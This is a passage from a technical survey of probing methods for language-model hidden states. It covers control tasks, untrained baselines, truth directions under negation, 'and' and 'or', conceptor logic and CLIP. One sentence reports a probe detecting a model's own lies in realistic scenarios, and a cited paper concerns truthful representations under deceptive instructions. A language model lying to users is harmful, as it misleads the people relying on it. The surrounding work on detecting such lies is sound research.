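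Shuffled labels can reveal whether information about the test examples has leaked into the probe's training. If a probe beats chance on shuffled labels, the analyst probably made a mistake in scaling or splitting the data. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) uses this check in a method for detecting whether a model has seen a set of test questions before.

Braun also compares the probe with a baseline classifier that uses only surface features of the text. In simulated data without contamination, the simplest version of this comparison gave a false alarm 3 percent of the time when the baseline had 96 features and 99 percent of the time when it had 1,200. The larger baseline was harder to fit from the same number of examples, so its accuracy fell from 65 to 57 percent and the hidden states looked informative by comparison. A control should therefore be as easy to fit as the probe or operator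 it checks.

### Controls for a particular shortcut

Random labels are most informative when they leave one suspected shortcut intact and remove everything else. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, for example, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models write out their reasoning on 25 tasks and saved the hidden state at each token. They then inserted each state into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They trained a linear probe to predict this outcome from the state alone.

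The likely shortcut here is position. States from early in the reasoning lead to a correct answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting how far along a state is. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls around this:

- **Labels fixed by position.** All states at position 12, say, get the same random label. This is Hewitt and Liang's task with positions instead of words.
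- **Labels shuffled within each position.** The states at position 12 keep their real labels as a group, but in random order. Each position therefore has its true success rate, and a probe can learn nothing beyond that.

| AUROC, average of 25 tasks | Real labels | Fixed by position | Shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

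So position explains only a small part of the result. The real probe beat the shuffled control on every task for both models, but on the task of judging causes, Qwen's probe reached only 0.524, slightly worse than the control with fixed labels.

The same design would suit a truth probe. If the training set contains more true statements about geography than about chemistry, a probe can gain accuracy by detecting the topic. An analyst could measure that gain by shuffling the truth labels within each topic.

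### How much a matrix can memorize

A linear truth probe on 4,096-dimensional states has 4,096 weights plus an offset, while a linear operator on the same states has about 16.8 million weights.

With this many weights, an operator can fit nonsense. Let the columns of F be the training states and the columns of G any targets whatsoever. If the training states are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, then FᵀF has an inverse, and the matrix

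N = G(FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀ

satisfies NF = G. It sends every training state exactly to its target. For example, take the states (1, 1) and (1, −1) from the toy case and demand the arbitrary outputs (3, 0) and (−1, 2). The matrix [1 2; 1 −1] produces both.

Up to 4,096 states of 4,096 numbers each can be linearly independent, and a linear operator can map linearly independent states to any targets. A perfect fit to fewer than 4,096 pairs is therefore no evidence of a logical operation. With more pairs, the operator can no longer fit arbitrary targets exactly, but it can still fit them partly. If the targets are random and centred on zero, a least-squares fit to n pairs of d-dimensional vectors accounts for about d/n of their variance, or 41 percent for 10,000 pairs of 4,096-dimensional vectors.

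Aina's "not" matrix for word vectors reached an average cosine similarity of 0.9 on its 567 training pairs. If the vectors had 400 dimensions, as in Aina's later work, plain least squares would account for 400/567, or 71 percent, of the variance of random targets, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about √0.71 = 0.84. In that case, 0.9 is only slightly better than the same method would achieve on random pairs.

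### A control for fitted operators

Hewitt and Liang's idea can be adapted to operators by randomizing each statement's partner instead of a tag. The following design is an unpublished proposal and has no results yet.

1. Collect statements in several wordings each, together with their negations.
2. Give each statement a fixed wrong partner by shuffling the negations until no statement has its own. "Paris is in France" might always go with "Gold is not a gas", however the sentence about Paris is worded.
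3. Refit the operator to these pairs, with the same number of pairs and the same penalty on large weights.
4. Test both the real and the control operator on known statements in new wordings, and then on new statements.

| Fitted to | Known statements, new wordings | New statements |
|---|---|---|
| Real negations | can succeed by memorizing or by a general operation | can't succeed by memorizing individual statements |
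| Wrong partners | can succeed only by memorizing | should be at chance |

Suppose the real operator finds the right partner for 90 percent of known statements and the control operator does so for 85 percent. The 90 percent would be weak evidence that the real operator had learned negation, because the same kind of map does nearly as well on meaningless pairs. If the real operator also dropped to 40 percent on new statements, it would probably have memorized many of the known statements it matched correctly.

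On new statements, the control can only detect leaks, because nothing connects a new statement to a randomly drawn partner. Mehrafarin and Konstas had the same problem when they applied each probe to other tasks. The labels fixed by position were useless because one task's random labels are unrelated to another's, so they used only the labels shuffled within position. These gave an AUROC of 0.518 for Llama, compared with 0.663 for the real probes.

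Comparing distances would make the real operator look selective even if it did nothing, because the identity baseline is high for the real pairs and low for the wrong ones. A better score would count how often the output is closer to the right target than to any other candidate, and would include the original statement among the candidates so that an unchanged state fails.

A polarity probe would be a poor choice of score, because every wrong partner is still a negated statement. The control operator could learn to make any state look negated, and it would then score well on new statements too. Kletz and colleagues' 99.9 percent for new verbs comes from this kind of probe. Testing on new verbs rules out verb-by-verb memorization, but the probe couldn't show whether "buy" had become "not buy" or "not paint".

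For "and", the analyst would assign each pair of statements a wrong target. An additive operator of the form M(f + f′), which Andreas and Klein used, can memorize few of these targets. For example, 100 statements with one state each form 4,950 pairs, but the sums span at most 100 dimensions, so the operator can match arbitrary targets exactly for at most 100 linearly independent sums. A bilinear map could memorize a separate target for every pair if the 100 states are linearly independent, so the control matters much more for it.

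### Untrained networks

Another baseline keeps the real labels but replaces the trained network with one whose weights are random. If a probe does equally well on both networks, its accuracy isn't evidence of anything learned in training.

The results depend heavily on how much of the network the researchers reset. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and passed them through untrained layers. Their linear probe scored 96.3 on tagging, compared with 97.2 for ELMo's first trained layer. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, also kept ELMo's word vectors and found scores of 95.7 with untrained layers and 97.8 with trained ones. But when Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, reset all of GPT-2's weights, including its word vectors, a linear probe's score fell from 89.6 to 38.8.

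The probe can score high on untrained layers because most words have one usual part of speech, and random layers still preserve information about the input word. Hewitt and Liang's control task supports this explanation. The linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained layers and 31.4 on ELMo's second trained layer, so the probe could read word identity more easily from the untrained layers.

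An untrained baseline would be especially useful for negation. Even in a network with random weights, the states for "X" and "not X" differ because one sentence has an extra word, so an operator that only adds traces of "not" may work there too. An operator that reverses truth on new statements should fail there, because the network hasn't learned any facts, such as where Paris is. The baseline has to use the same kind of map as the trained model, since a sufficiently complex map can make even an untrained network appear to follow a chosen algorithm. This problem also affects interventions.

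### Description length

Accuracy doesn't measure the effort a probe needs to achieve it, so Voita and Titov measure that effort in bits. They imagine that Alice knows the hidden states and their labels, while Bob knows only the states, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have the same probe and it gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and about 0.01 bits for p = 0.99. Sending one of 45 equally likely tags takes 5.5 bits.

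Bob doesn't have the trained probe at the start, so its cost has to count as well. In the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks:

1. Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels without a probe.
2. Both train the same probe on these labels.
3. Alice uses the probe to send the next block.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels are through.

If the labels follow a simple rule, the probe learns it early and the labels in the remaining blocks take few bits to encode, whereas a probe that has to memorize each word's label keeps needing many bits per block for much longer.

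| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags still took almost twice as many bits to encode. Across ten probe designs tested on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight cases, while description length was never shorter for them.

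A different code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results. It also removes units that the probe doesn't need. A probe on ELMo's first layer started with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each and kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but 272 and 260 for the random ones.

A simple version for operators would be to refit the map on 100, 200, 400 and more pairs and measure how quickly the score on new statements rises. But a short description only shows that the regularity is strong within the data at hand, because a rule that holds only for sentences about cities could also have a very short description.

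### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea of weakening a probe to make it more selective. They define the goal of probing as measuring the information that a hidden state R carries about a label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. The average number of bits a probe needs per label can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that average from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information the state carries about the label. The best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, however complex it is. In their view, a probe learning the task is no different from the state encoding the answer.

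Pimentel and colleagues then show that this definition makes the question trivial. If no two sentences produce the same hidden states, one could in principle recover the sentence from its states, so the states contain exactly as much information about the labels as the sentence does. They conclude that researchers should study how easily a probe can extract the information, but they leave open how to define ease.

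The same reasoning applies to operators. If every statement has its own hidden state, some map always sends each state to the state of the statement's negation, even if that map is only a lookup table. Such a map therefore shows nothing about negation unless it is simple and also works for statements it wasn't fitted to.

They also ask why a probe should lose credit for memorizing, given that people learn vocabulary by memorizing words. In the control task, the ideal probe is a lookup table that returns each word's training label and guesses the most common label for unknown words. The objection is reasonable for parts of speech but much weaker for logical operators. "Not" does the same thing to every statement, so an operator that has to be learned separately for each case lacks the generality that makes negation logical.

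Pimentel and colleagues use word vectors that ignore the sentence, rather than random labels, as the baseline for BERT's hidden states. They estimated that BERT provided more information than this baseline about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in all eleven, but by at most 12 percent of the total uncertainty. Most of the information needed for tagging is apparently available from the words alone. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues that controlling the labels and controlling the hidden states are equivalent as long as the control is randomized, so the two approaches may differ less in practice than the dispute suggests.

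Besides ordinary probes, Li and colleagues tested a method that has no separate classifier. They trained a series of vectors to place before the sentence, then read the tag from GPT-2's next-token prediction.

| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
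| Probe with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |

Prompting is the least selective method by Hewitt and Liang's measure, with a difference of 19.8 points on the trained model. But it also learns the least on its own, judged by its score on the untrained model, where it gets 13.1 on real tags, barely better than the 12.6 from always guessing the most common tag.

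A control score reflects both the probe and the hidden states. When Li and colleagues reset GPT-2's weights, the score fell by 13 to 67 points. Hewitt and Liang had written that only the probe itself can learn a control task, which implies that the score shouldn't depend much on the network. The hidden states don't contain the task's random tags, but they do contain each word's identity, and training makes that identity easier to use.

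Selectivity is still informative when the real and control tasks use the same states, but comparisons between layers or models are harder to interpret. If an operator's selectivity rose from one layer to the next, negation might have become more regular, or the identity of each statement might have become harder to decode from the states.

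## Transfer tests: do truth probes survive negation, conjunction and disjunction?

As the theory section suggested, an operator that acts only on truth values needs one direction that gives the truth value of every statement, whether plain, negated or compound. Researchers check for this direction with transfer tests. They fit a truth probe to plain statements such as "Paris is in France", then score it without retraining on negated statements or statements joined by "and" or "or".

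Memorizing the data it was fitted on doesn't help a probe classify negated statements. A probe that had learned only which cities go with which countries would score "Paris is not in France" higher than "Paris is not in Germany", and its AUROC on negated statements would be close to 0. Such a score therefore suggests that the probe detects whether the claim without the "not" is true and ignores the negation.

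### Early failures under negation

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks to separate true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. These classifiers failed when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on statements containing "not". They had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built simple datasets to study this in LLaMA-2 models. One contains sentences like "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine", and another contains the same sentences with "not". For each dataset, they subtracted the average hidden state and plotted the states along the directions in which they varied most.

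In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements separated clearly in both datasets, but the angle between the two directions of separation changed across layers. In early layers the directions were opposite, so true negated statements lay on the same side as false affirmative ones. In later layers they were at right angles, and in still later layers they aligned. Statements with "larger than" and "smaller than" also separated in opposite directions in the 13B model, but in the same direction in the 70B model.

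Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like "close association", which Paris has with France but not with Germany. This feature correlates positively with truth in affirmative statements and negatively in negated ones. So does the probability of the text. For the 70B model, the correlation between probability and truth was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones, because "France" is the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". A probe that detected close association or probability rather than truth could therefore do very well on affirmative statements.

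Training probes on both affirmative and negated statements about cities improved their average accuracy on other datasets. Most of the gain came from negated statements about the meanings of Spanish words, so the probes had learned something about "not" that carried over to a new topic. Adding "smaller than" statements to training data of "larger than" statements also improved accuracy, although neither kind resembles most of the test sentences.

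### A general direction and a polarity-dependent one

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the failures with two truth directions. The general direction t_G separates true from false statements, whether affirmative or negated. The polarity-dependent direction t_P also separates them, but with opposite signs for the two types.

Let τ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, write the model as

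x ≈ μ + τt_G + τp t_P,

where x is the hidden state and μ is the average state of the dataset that the statement comes from.

The product τp is 1 if the core claim is true and −1 if it is false. For "Paris is not in Germany", τ is 1 and p is −1, so τp is −1, and the core claim that Paris is in Germany is false. The component along t_P therefore represents the truth of the core claim, and the component along t_G represents the truth of the whole statement. The truth of the whole statement is the XOR of the core claim and the negation, as shown in the theory section, so the model has to compute it with a non-linear step.

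To see why probes fail, suppose an analyst fits a mean-difference probe to affirmative statements.

1. For affirmative statements, p = 1, so x − μ = τ(t_G + t_P).
2. The average true state minus the average false state is 2(t_G + t_P). The factor of 2 doesn't affect the ranking, so we can use w = t_G + t_P as the probe.
3. Let g and k be the lengths of t_G and t_P, and assume that the two directions are at right angles. The probe's score for any statement is then

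wᵀ(x − μ) = τ(g² + pk²).

For affirmative statements this is τ(g² + k²), which always has the right sign. For negated statements it is τ(g² − k²), so the probe works if g is larger than k, can't separate true from false if g and k are equal, and ranks every pair backwards if k is larger. The formula for negated statements holds even if t_G and t_P are not at right angles, because the extra terms cancel.

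For example, take t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2):

| Statement | τ | p | x − μ | Probe fitted to affirmative statements, w = (1, 2) | Probe fitted to both polarities, w = (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Paris is in Germany | −1 | 1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Germany | 1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

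The probe fitted to affirmative statements has an AUROC of 1 on affirmative statements and 0 on negated ones. If the fitting data contain equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the t_P components cancel in the averages and only t_G remains. This explains why adding negated statements helped Marks and Tegmark's probes.

In this equation, negating a statement reverses both τ and p but leaves τp the same. A negation operator should therefore reverse the component along t_G, preserve the component along t_P, and shift the average from that of affirmative statements to that of negated ones.

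Bürger and colleagues built a probe on this idea, called TTPD (training of truth and polarity direction). *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. Subtract the overall average from the hidden states of affirmative and negated statements.
2. Fit a truth direction to the truth labels by least squares.
3. Fit a polarity direction to the polarity labels by logistic regression.
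4. Classify each statement from its components along these two directions.

The polarity direction in step 3 separates affirmative from negated statements regardless of truth, so it is not the same as t_P. It lets the probe adjust for the different averages of the two groups.

According to the Alignment Forum summary of *Truth is Universal*, TTPD classified 94 percent of simple statements correctly. It also detected the model's own lies in realistic scenarios with 95 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for logistic regression. This is strong evidence that t_G is useful beyond the statements used to fit it. According to the summary, there is still no reliable way to tell from a hidden state whether the model treats a statement as affirmative, negated or neither, a problem that matters for operators.

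### How the balance changes between layers

If the explanation is right, a probe's performance on negated statements should depend on the relative sizes of g and k, which can differ between layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted a probe to affirmative statements about cities at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on negated ones.

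From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, however, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers, a failure that tests on affirmative statements alone would have missed.

Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variance in the hidden states each direction explained:

| Layer | Share along t_P | Share along t_G | What the equation predicts for negated statements |
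|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.38 | about 0.10 | reversed |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 | no separation |
| 16 | falling | larger than t_P's | correct |

These shares are roughly proportional to k² and g², so the prediction fits well. The prediction also accounts for the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw in a different model. True and false statements separate along t_G + t_P when they are affirmative and along t_G − t_P when they are negated, and the cosine similarity between these directions is (g² − k²)/(g² + k²). With the shares above, it is −0.58 at layer 7 (about 126 degrees) and 0 at layer 12 (a right angle), and it approaches 1 as t_P fades.

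The equation isn't a complete description, though. The two shares add up to only 0.48 at layer 7 and 0.66 at layer 12, so much of the truth-related variance probably lies along other directions. Poulis and colleagues also used logistic regression, which can learn a direction that differs from the mean difference.

An AUROC near 0 on the negated test set means that the early probes detect the core claim. Every statement in that set has the same polarity, so a probe that detected only polarity would score 0.5. The paper's conclusion that the early probes mainly capture polarity therefore isn't quite right.

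The layer also matters in a disagreement over the two-dimensional structure. Bürger and colleagues call the structure universal because they found it in several models, including Gemma-7B, LLaMA2-13B and LLaMA3-8B. Poulis and colleagues argue that the layer studied, layer 12, happens to fall in a transition between core-claim truth and general truth. Both claims can be right, since the same transition may occur in many models. An analyst who wants to read truth from a single direction would still do better to use a later layer.

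### Does negation require a larger model?

*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributed the failures under negation to weaker models. The researchers first checked that the truth direction wasn't an artifact of the probes. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, and 1.0 with its trained weights.

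They then fitted the probes to affirmative statements on six topics, such as cities, chemical symbols and inventors, and tested them on the negations of those statements.

| Model | Topics on which the probes succeeded |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

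The trend is clear, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. A probe at 0.55 passes, although it ranks 45 percent of true–false pairs backwards. A probe at 0.02 fails, although it separates true from false statements almost perfectly, with the sign reversed. The number of successes therefore doesn't show how well a probe worked, or whether a failed probe detected nothing or tracked the truth of the core claim instead of the whole statement.

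Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the variation within each class. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P in balance in the instruct version, so transfer at that layer could easily succeed on one topic and fail on another. Poulis and colleagues found consistently strong transfer among plain, negated and conjoined statements about cities in all four models they studied, two of which had only about 2 and 3 billion parameters. Model size may still matter, but the choice of layer could explain some of the failures in Bao and colleagues' table.

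A probe that seems to respond to negation may only be responding to an extra word. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) used a control for this that replaces "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The study measured, in 16 models, how consistently a probe trained without truth labels treated each harmful claim and its negation as opposites.

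When "ttt" replaces "not", the two sentences no longer contradict each other, so the consistency scores should get worse. They did in models whose scores had been good, but not in models without a robust separation, so whatever the probe had found in those models probably didn't depend on "not". The same control would work for a transfer test on factual statements. A probe should rank "Paris is ttt in France" above "Paris is ttt in Germany", and reverse that order only when "not" replaces "ttt".

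### "And" and "or"

Bao and colleagues trained the probes on all the plain statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe had an AUROC above 0.5 on every topic for both connectives. The probes did noticeably better on "and" than on "or" for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words.

Bao and colleagues suggest that the model finds disjunctions harder to interpret. The models' own answers support this. Long and colleagues asked several models to label statements "True" or "False", with the following accuracy:

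| Model | Affirmative | Negated | And | Or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97% | 94% | 93% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 98% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 98% | 96% | 94% | 81% |
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 91% | 89% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 94% | 90% | 90% | 55% |

Some of these models barely beat guessing on "or". If the pairs follow Marks and Tegmark's sampling, both parts are true in only 9 percent of the disjunctions. A model that took "or" to mean that only one part can be true, as the wording in this family of datasets ("It is the case either that … or that …") might suggest, would therefore lose at most 9 points. A model that treated "or" as "and" would score 59 percent, which is much closer to the weakest results.

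High probe scores on compound statements are also weaker evidence than they appear, because a probe could achieve them without detecting the connective. Suppose the probe's output is the average truth of the two parts, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Marks and Tegmark made each part true with a probability of about 0.71 for "and" and 0.29 for "or", so that half of the compound statements in each dataset are true.

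| Parts | Average | With "and" | With "or" | Share of the "and" set | Share of the "or" set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | true | true | 50% | 9% |
| One true | 0.5 | false | true | 41% | 41% |
| Both false | 0 | false | false | 9% | 50% |

The averaging probe has an AUROC of 1 on both the "and" set and the "or" set, although it gives "A and B" exactly the same score as "A or B". In the "and" set, every true statement scores 1 and every false one scores 0.5 or less. In the "or" set, every true statement scores at least 0.5 and every false one scores 0. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so it is 1 on both sets even though "and" needs a cut-off between 0.5 and 1 and "or" needs one between 0 and 0.5.

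Measuring accuracy instead doesn't solve the problem if the analyst centres each dataset separately, as Marks and Tegmark did. The average score is 0.71 in the "and" set and 0.29 in the "or" set, so after centring, a pair with one true part scores −0.21 in the "and" set and +0.21 in the "or" set. A cut-off of 0 then classifies every statement correctly, but the information about the connective comes from the analyst, who sorted the statements into two datasets.

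A probe that detected only whether the second statement was true would still have an AUROC of 0.79 on either of Marks and Tegmark's sets, which counts as a success by Bao and colleagues' rule.

Averaging can't be the whole explanation for Bao and colleagues' results, since it predicts equal scores for "and" and "or" when the two sets mirror each other. But their test can't show how much of the success comes from the connective. An analyst could measure this by joining a true and a false statement once with "and" and once with "or", repeating this for many pairs, and applying the same cut-off to all the resulting sentences. For example, "Paris is in France and gold is a gas" is false, while the version with "or" is true. An averaging probe gives both versions the same score, so its AUROC on such pairs is 0.5.

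A probe could pass this test just by detecting the word "or", so the set should also include pairs in which both parts are true or both are false. A crude rule could still get every statement right by counting the true parts, adding 1 if the connective is "or", and calling the statement true if the total is at least 2. Adding statements of the form "exactly one of these is true" would exclude every rule of this kind, because those statements express XOR, which a sum with a cut-off can't compute.

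The nearest existing test is a counting task by Poulis and colleagues, which uses statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" followed by five cities. A statement is true only if the number of cities in Germany matches the number it gives, so the number of true parts isn't enough to judge it. Probes fitted to plain statements transferred well to conjunctions but much worse to counting. A probe fitted to the version with two cities, which the model can solve like a conjunction, had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the version with five.

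We would expect this if the probes succeeded on "and" by adding up the truth of the parts. But the model itself may also have failed to count the cities. A probe fitted directly to the five-city statements reached only 0.82, and performance already fell when the list grew from two cities to three. The statements were also longer, so the experiment doesn't isolate the logical difficulty.

### Is t_G itself a combination of other features?

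The discovery of t_P suggests that t_G may contain similar undetected components. A commenter on the Alignment Forum summary of *Truth is Universal* asked whether t_G might be a linear combination of features such as "true XOR French" or "true and at the end of a sentence".

If all the fitting statements are in English, "true XOR French" has the same value as "true" for every one of them, so a probe can't distinguish the two. For French statements, the two have opposite values. The earlier derivation applies with language in place of polarity. Let ℓ be 1 for English and −1 for French, and let m be the size of the language-dependent component. A probe fitted to English statements then scores τ(g² + ℓm²), which has the opposite sign to τ on French statements if m is larger than g. Any property that all the fitting statements share could hide such a component. Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers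 were fitted only to affirmative statements, and the problem became apparent only when Levinstein and Herrmann tested them on negated ones.

The reply from *Truth is Universal* conceded that this couldn't be ruled out, because nobody can test every possible change in the data. But it noted that t_G, learned from simple statements ending in a full stop, also worked fairly well on new topics, new types of statement, different final punctuation and realistic lying scenarios, which it described as the most significant change. It agreed that high confidence would require many more tests, and expressed doubt that elementary features exist at all.

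This answer is reasonable because each successful test makes a particular hidden component less likely to be large. For instance, success with other punctuation is evidence against a strong dependence on the full stop. But these tests provide little evidence about properties that haven't varied yet.

A model may develop a general truth feature because keeping track of truth helps it predict text in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on such data, and it developed a linear separation between true and false. This shows that next-token prediction can produce such a feature, but not that t_G in a large model arose in the same way.

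Other results suggest that truth directions reflect more than whether a statement is true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) placed affirmed or negated premises before a statement and found that the premises changed the probes' outputs. This is appropriate when a premise is relevant to the statement, but irrelevant information also affected the outputs.

Poulis and colleagues found that the prompt strongly affects the directions that probes learn. They refitted the probes after putting "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For plain, negated and conjoined statements, the new directions were almost at right angles to those fitted without the instruction. Differently worded instructions gave directions similar to one another. When the researchers kept the question but removed "Answer:", the directions stayed close to the original ones, so the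 change may depend on whether the model is about to give an answer.

Given these findings, reversing the component of a hidden state along t_G would amount to negation only for the statement types, prompts and layers where that component tracks truth.

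## Predefined geometric operations applied to trained models

Reversing a hidden state along the direction t_G is a version of "not" that the analyst chooses in advance. It has no weights to estimate from example pairs, so it can't overfit them. But the model's space may not be arranged so that this reversal acts as negation.

### Conceptors

A conceptor is a matrix that preserves the parts of a hidden state that are typical of a concept and weakens the rest. Jaeger (2014), in *Controlling Recurrent Neural Networks by Conceptors*, introduced the idea for an older type of network. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, applied it to language models. To build a conceptor for sentiment, they collect the hidden states x of N sentences that express a sentiment and find the matrix C that minimizes

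(1/N) Σ‖x − Cx‖² + α⁻²‖C‖².

The first term is small if C returns the states almost unchanged, and the second is small if C has small entries. The number α, called the aperture, sets the balance between them. The solution is

C = R(R + α⁻²I)⁻¹,

where R = (1/N) Σxxᵀ records how far the states extend in each direction. If their mean square along one of R's main directions is σ, then C multiplies that component of any state by

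c = σ/(σ + α⁻²).

With α = 10, the factor is 0.99 for σ = 1, 0.5 for σ = 0.01 and 0.01 for σ = 0.0001. C is therefore a soft projection, which shrinks weaker directions more, without a sharp cutoff.

Conceptors have their own logical operations:

- NOT C = I − C
- A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹
- A OR B = NOT (NOT A AND NOT B)

NOT is the same involution that Lewis used on density matrices. Along a single direction, a conceptor is a number c between 0 and 1, and NOT turns it into 1 − c. AND turns a and b into ab/(a + b − ab), so combining c with itself gives c/(2 − c). For c = 0.5 this is 1/3, and a third copy lowers it to 1/4, so AND is not idempotent. "c AND NOT c" would be 0 in classical logic, but for c = 0.5 it is also 1/3.

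Idempotence fails because the operations also depend on how strong the data are. Jaeger defined OR by adding the R matrices of two data sources, so entering the same source twice doubles R. AND has the opposite effect, so C AND C is the conceptor obtained from half of R, or from the original R with the aperture divided by √2. De Morgan's laws hold by construction, but the distributive law fails. When a, b and c are all filters of 0.5, "a AND (b OR c)" gives 0.4 and "(a AND b) OR (a AND c)" gives 0.5.

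NOT negates a filter rather than a statement. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues pool positive and negative sentences, so their sentiment conceptor covers both "The film was good" and "The film was bad". Negating it gives a filter that weakens sentiment of either kind but cannot turn one sentence into the other. Negating a filter C twice returns C, but applying the negated filter, I − C, twice does not generally restore the original state. If I − C halves a component of the state, applying it again leaves a quarter of the component's original size.

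### Steering with AND and NOT

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested the operations on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They built each conceptor from 100 pairs of contrasting sentences and used it to modify the hidden states while the model answered multiple-choice questions. Each question had one option that matched both concepts, one for each concept alone, and one neutral option. They used 300 questions for each of two concept pairs, sentiment with political leaning and abortion with LGBTQ rights. The concepts' main directions overlap little in the first pair (0.19, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles) and more in the second (0.50). The table gives each option's average probability where the paper's text states it.

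| Concepts | Steering | Both | First only | Second only | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, politics | none | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| | first AND second | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.31 | – |
| | first AND NOT second | – | 0.33 | about 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Abortion, LGBTQ rights | none | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.31 | – |
| | first AND second | 0.34 | – | – | – |
| | first AND NOT second | – | 0.27 | 0.22 | – |

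Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that AND needs overlapping concepts, since it keeps only directions that both filters pass. However, AND raised the probability of "both" by 0.06 for the pair with little overlap and by 0.05 for the other pair. For the low-overlap pair, the model did not pick "both" as its top answer more often.

"Sentiment AND NOT politics" should make "politics only" and "both" less likely. But the probability of "politics only" hardly changed, and since the four probabilities must add up to 1, "both" must have stayed at about 0.27. The gain for "sentiment only" came from the neutral option. The result for abortion is better, because "LGBTQ rights only" clearly fell. But "both" and the neutral option together went from 0.49 to 0.51, so it isn't clear that the steering excluded LGBTQ rights wherever they appeared. These results also come from the best settings for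 each method.

The filters may also pass much more than the concepts they are named after. With an aperture of 10, the factors c of a Gemma-2-2B conceptor added up to between 196 and 198, out of a maximum of 200, one for each training sentence. Such a filter passes nearly every direction in which those sentences vary, including their topics and wording.

Steering with conceptors worked better than adding a vector. On 500 new prompts, a classifier gave the steered text a higher sentiment score than the original in 68 percent of cases, compared with 56 percent for two additive methods. Conceptors are therefore useful for steering, but this result is weak evidence that the model's space follows their algebra.

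### CLIP and the word "not"

Image-and-text models are better for testing negation because it is easy to check whether a picture contains a cat. The best known is OpenAI's CLIP, the model used for the *Similarity Is Not Logic* results in earlier sections. It has one network for images and one for text, and both produce vectors of length 1 in the same space. Training on 400 million captioned images brought the vectors of matching images and captions close together. To search a collection, CLIP ranks the images by their cosine similarity to the query.

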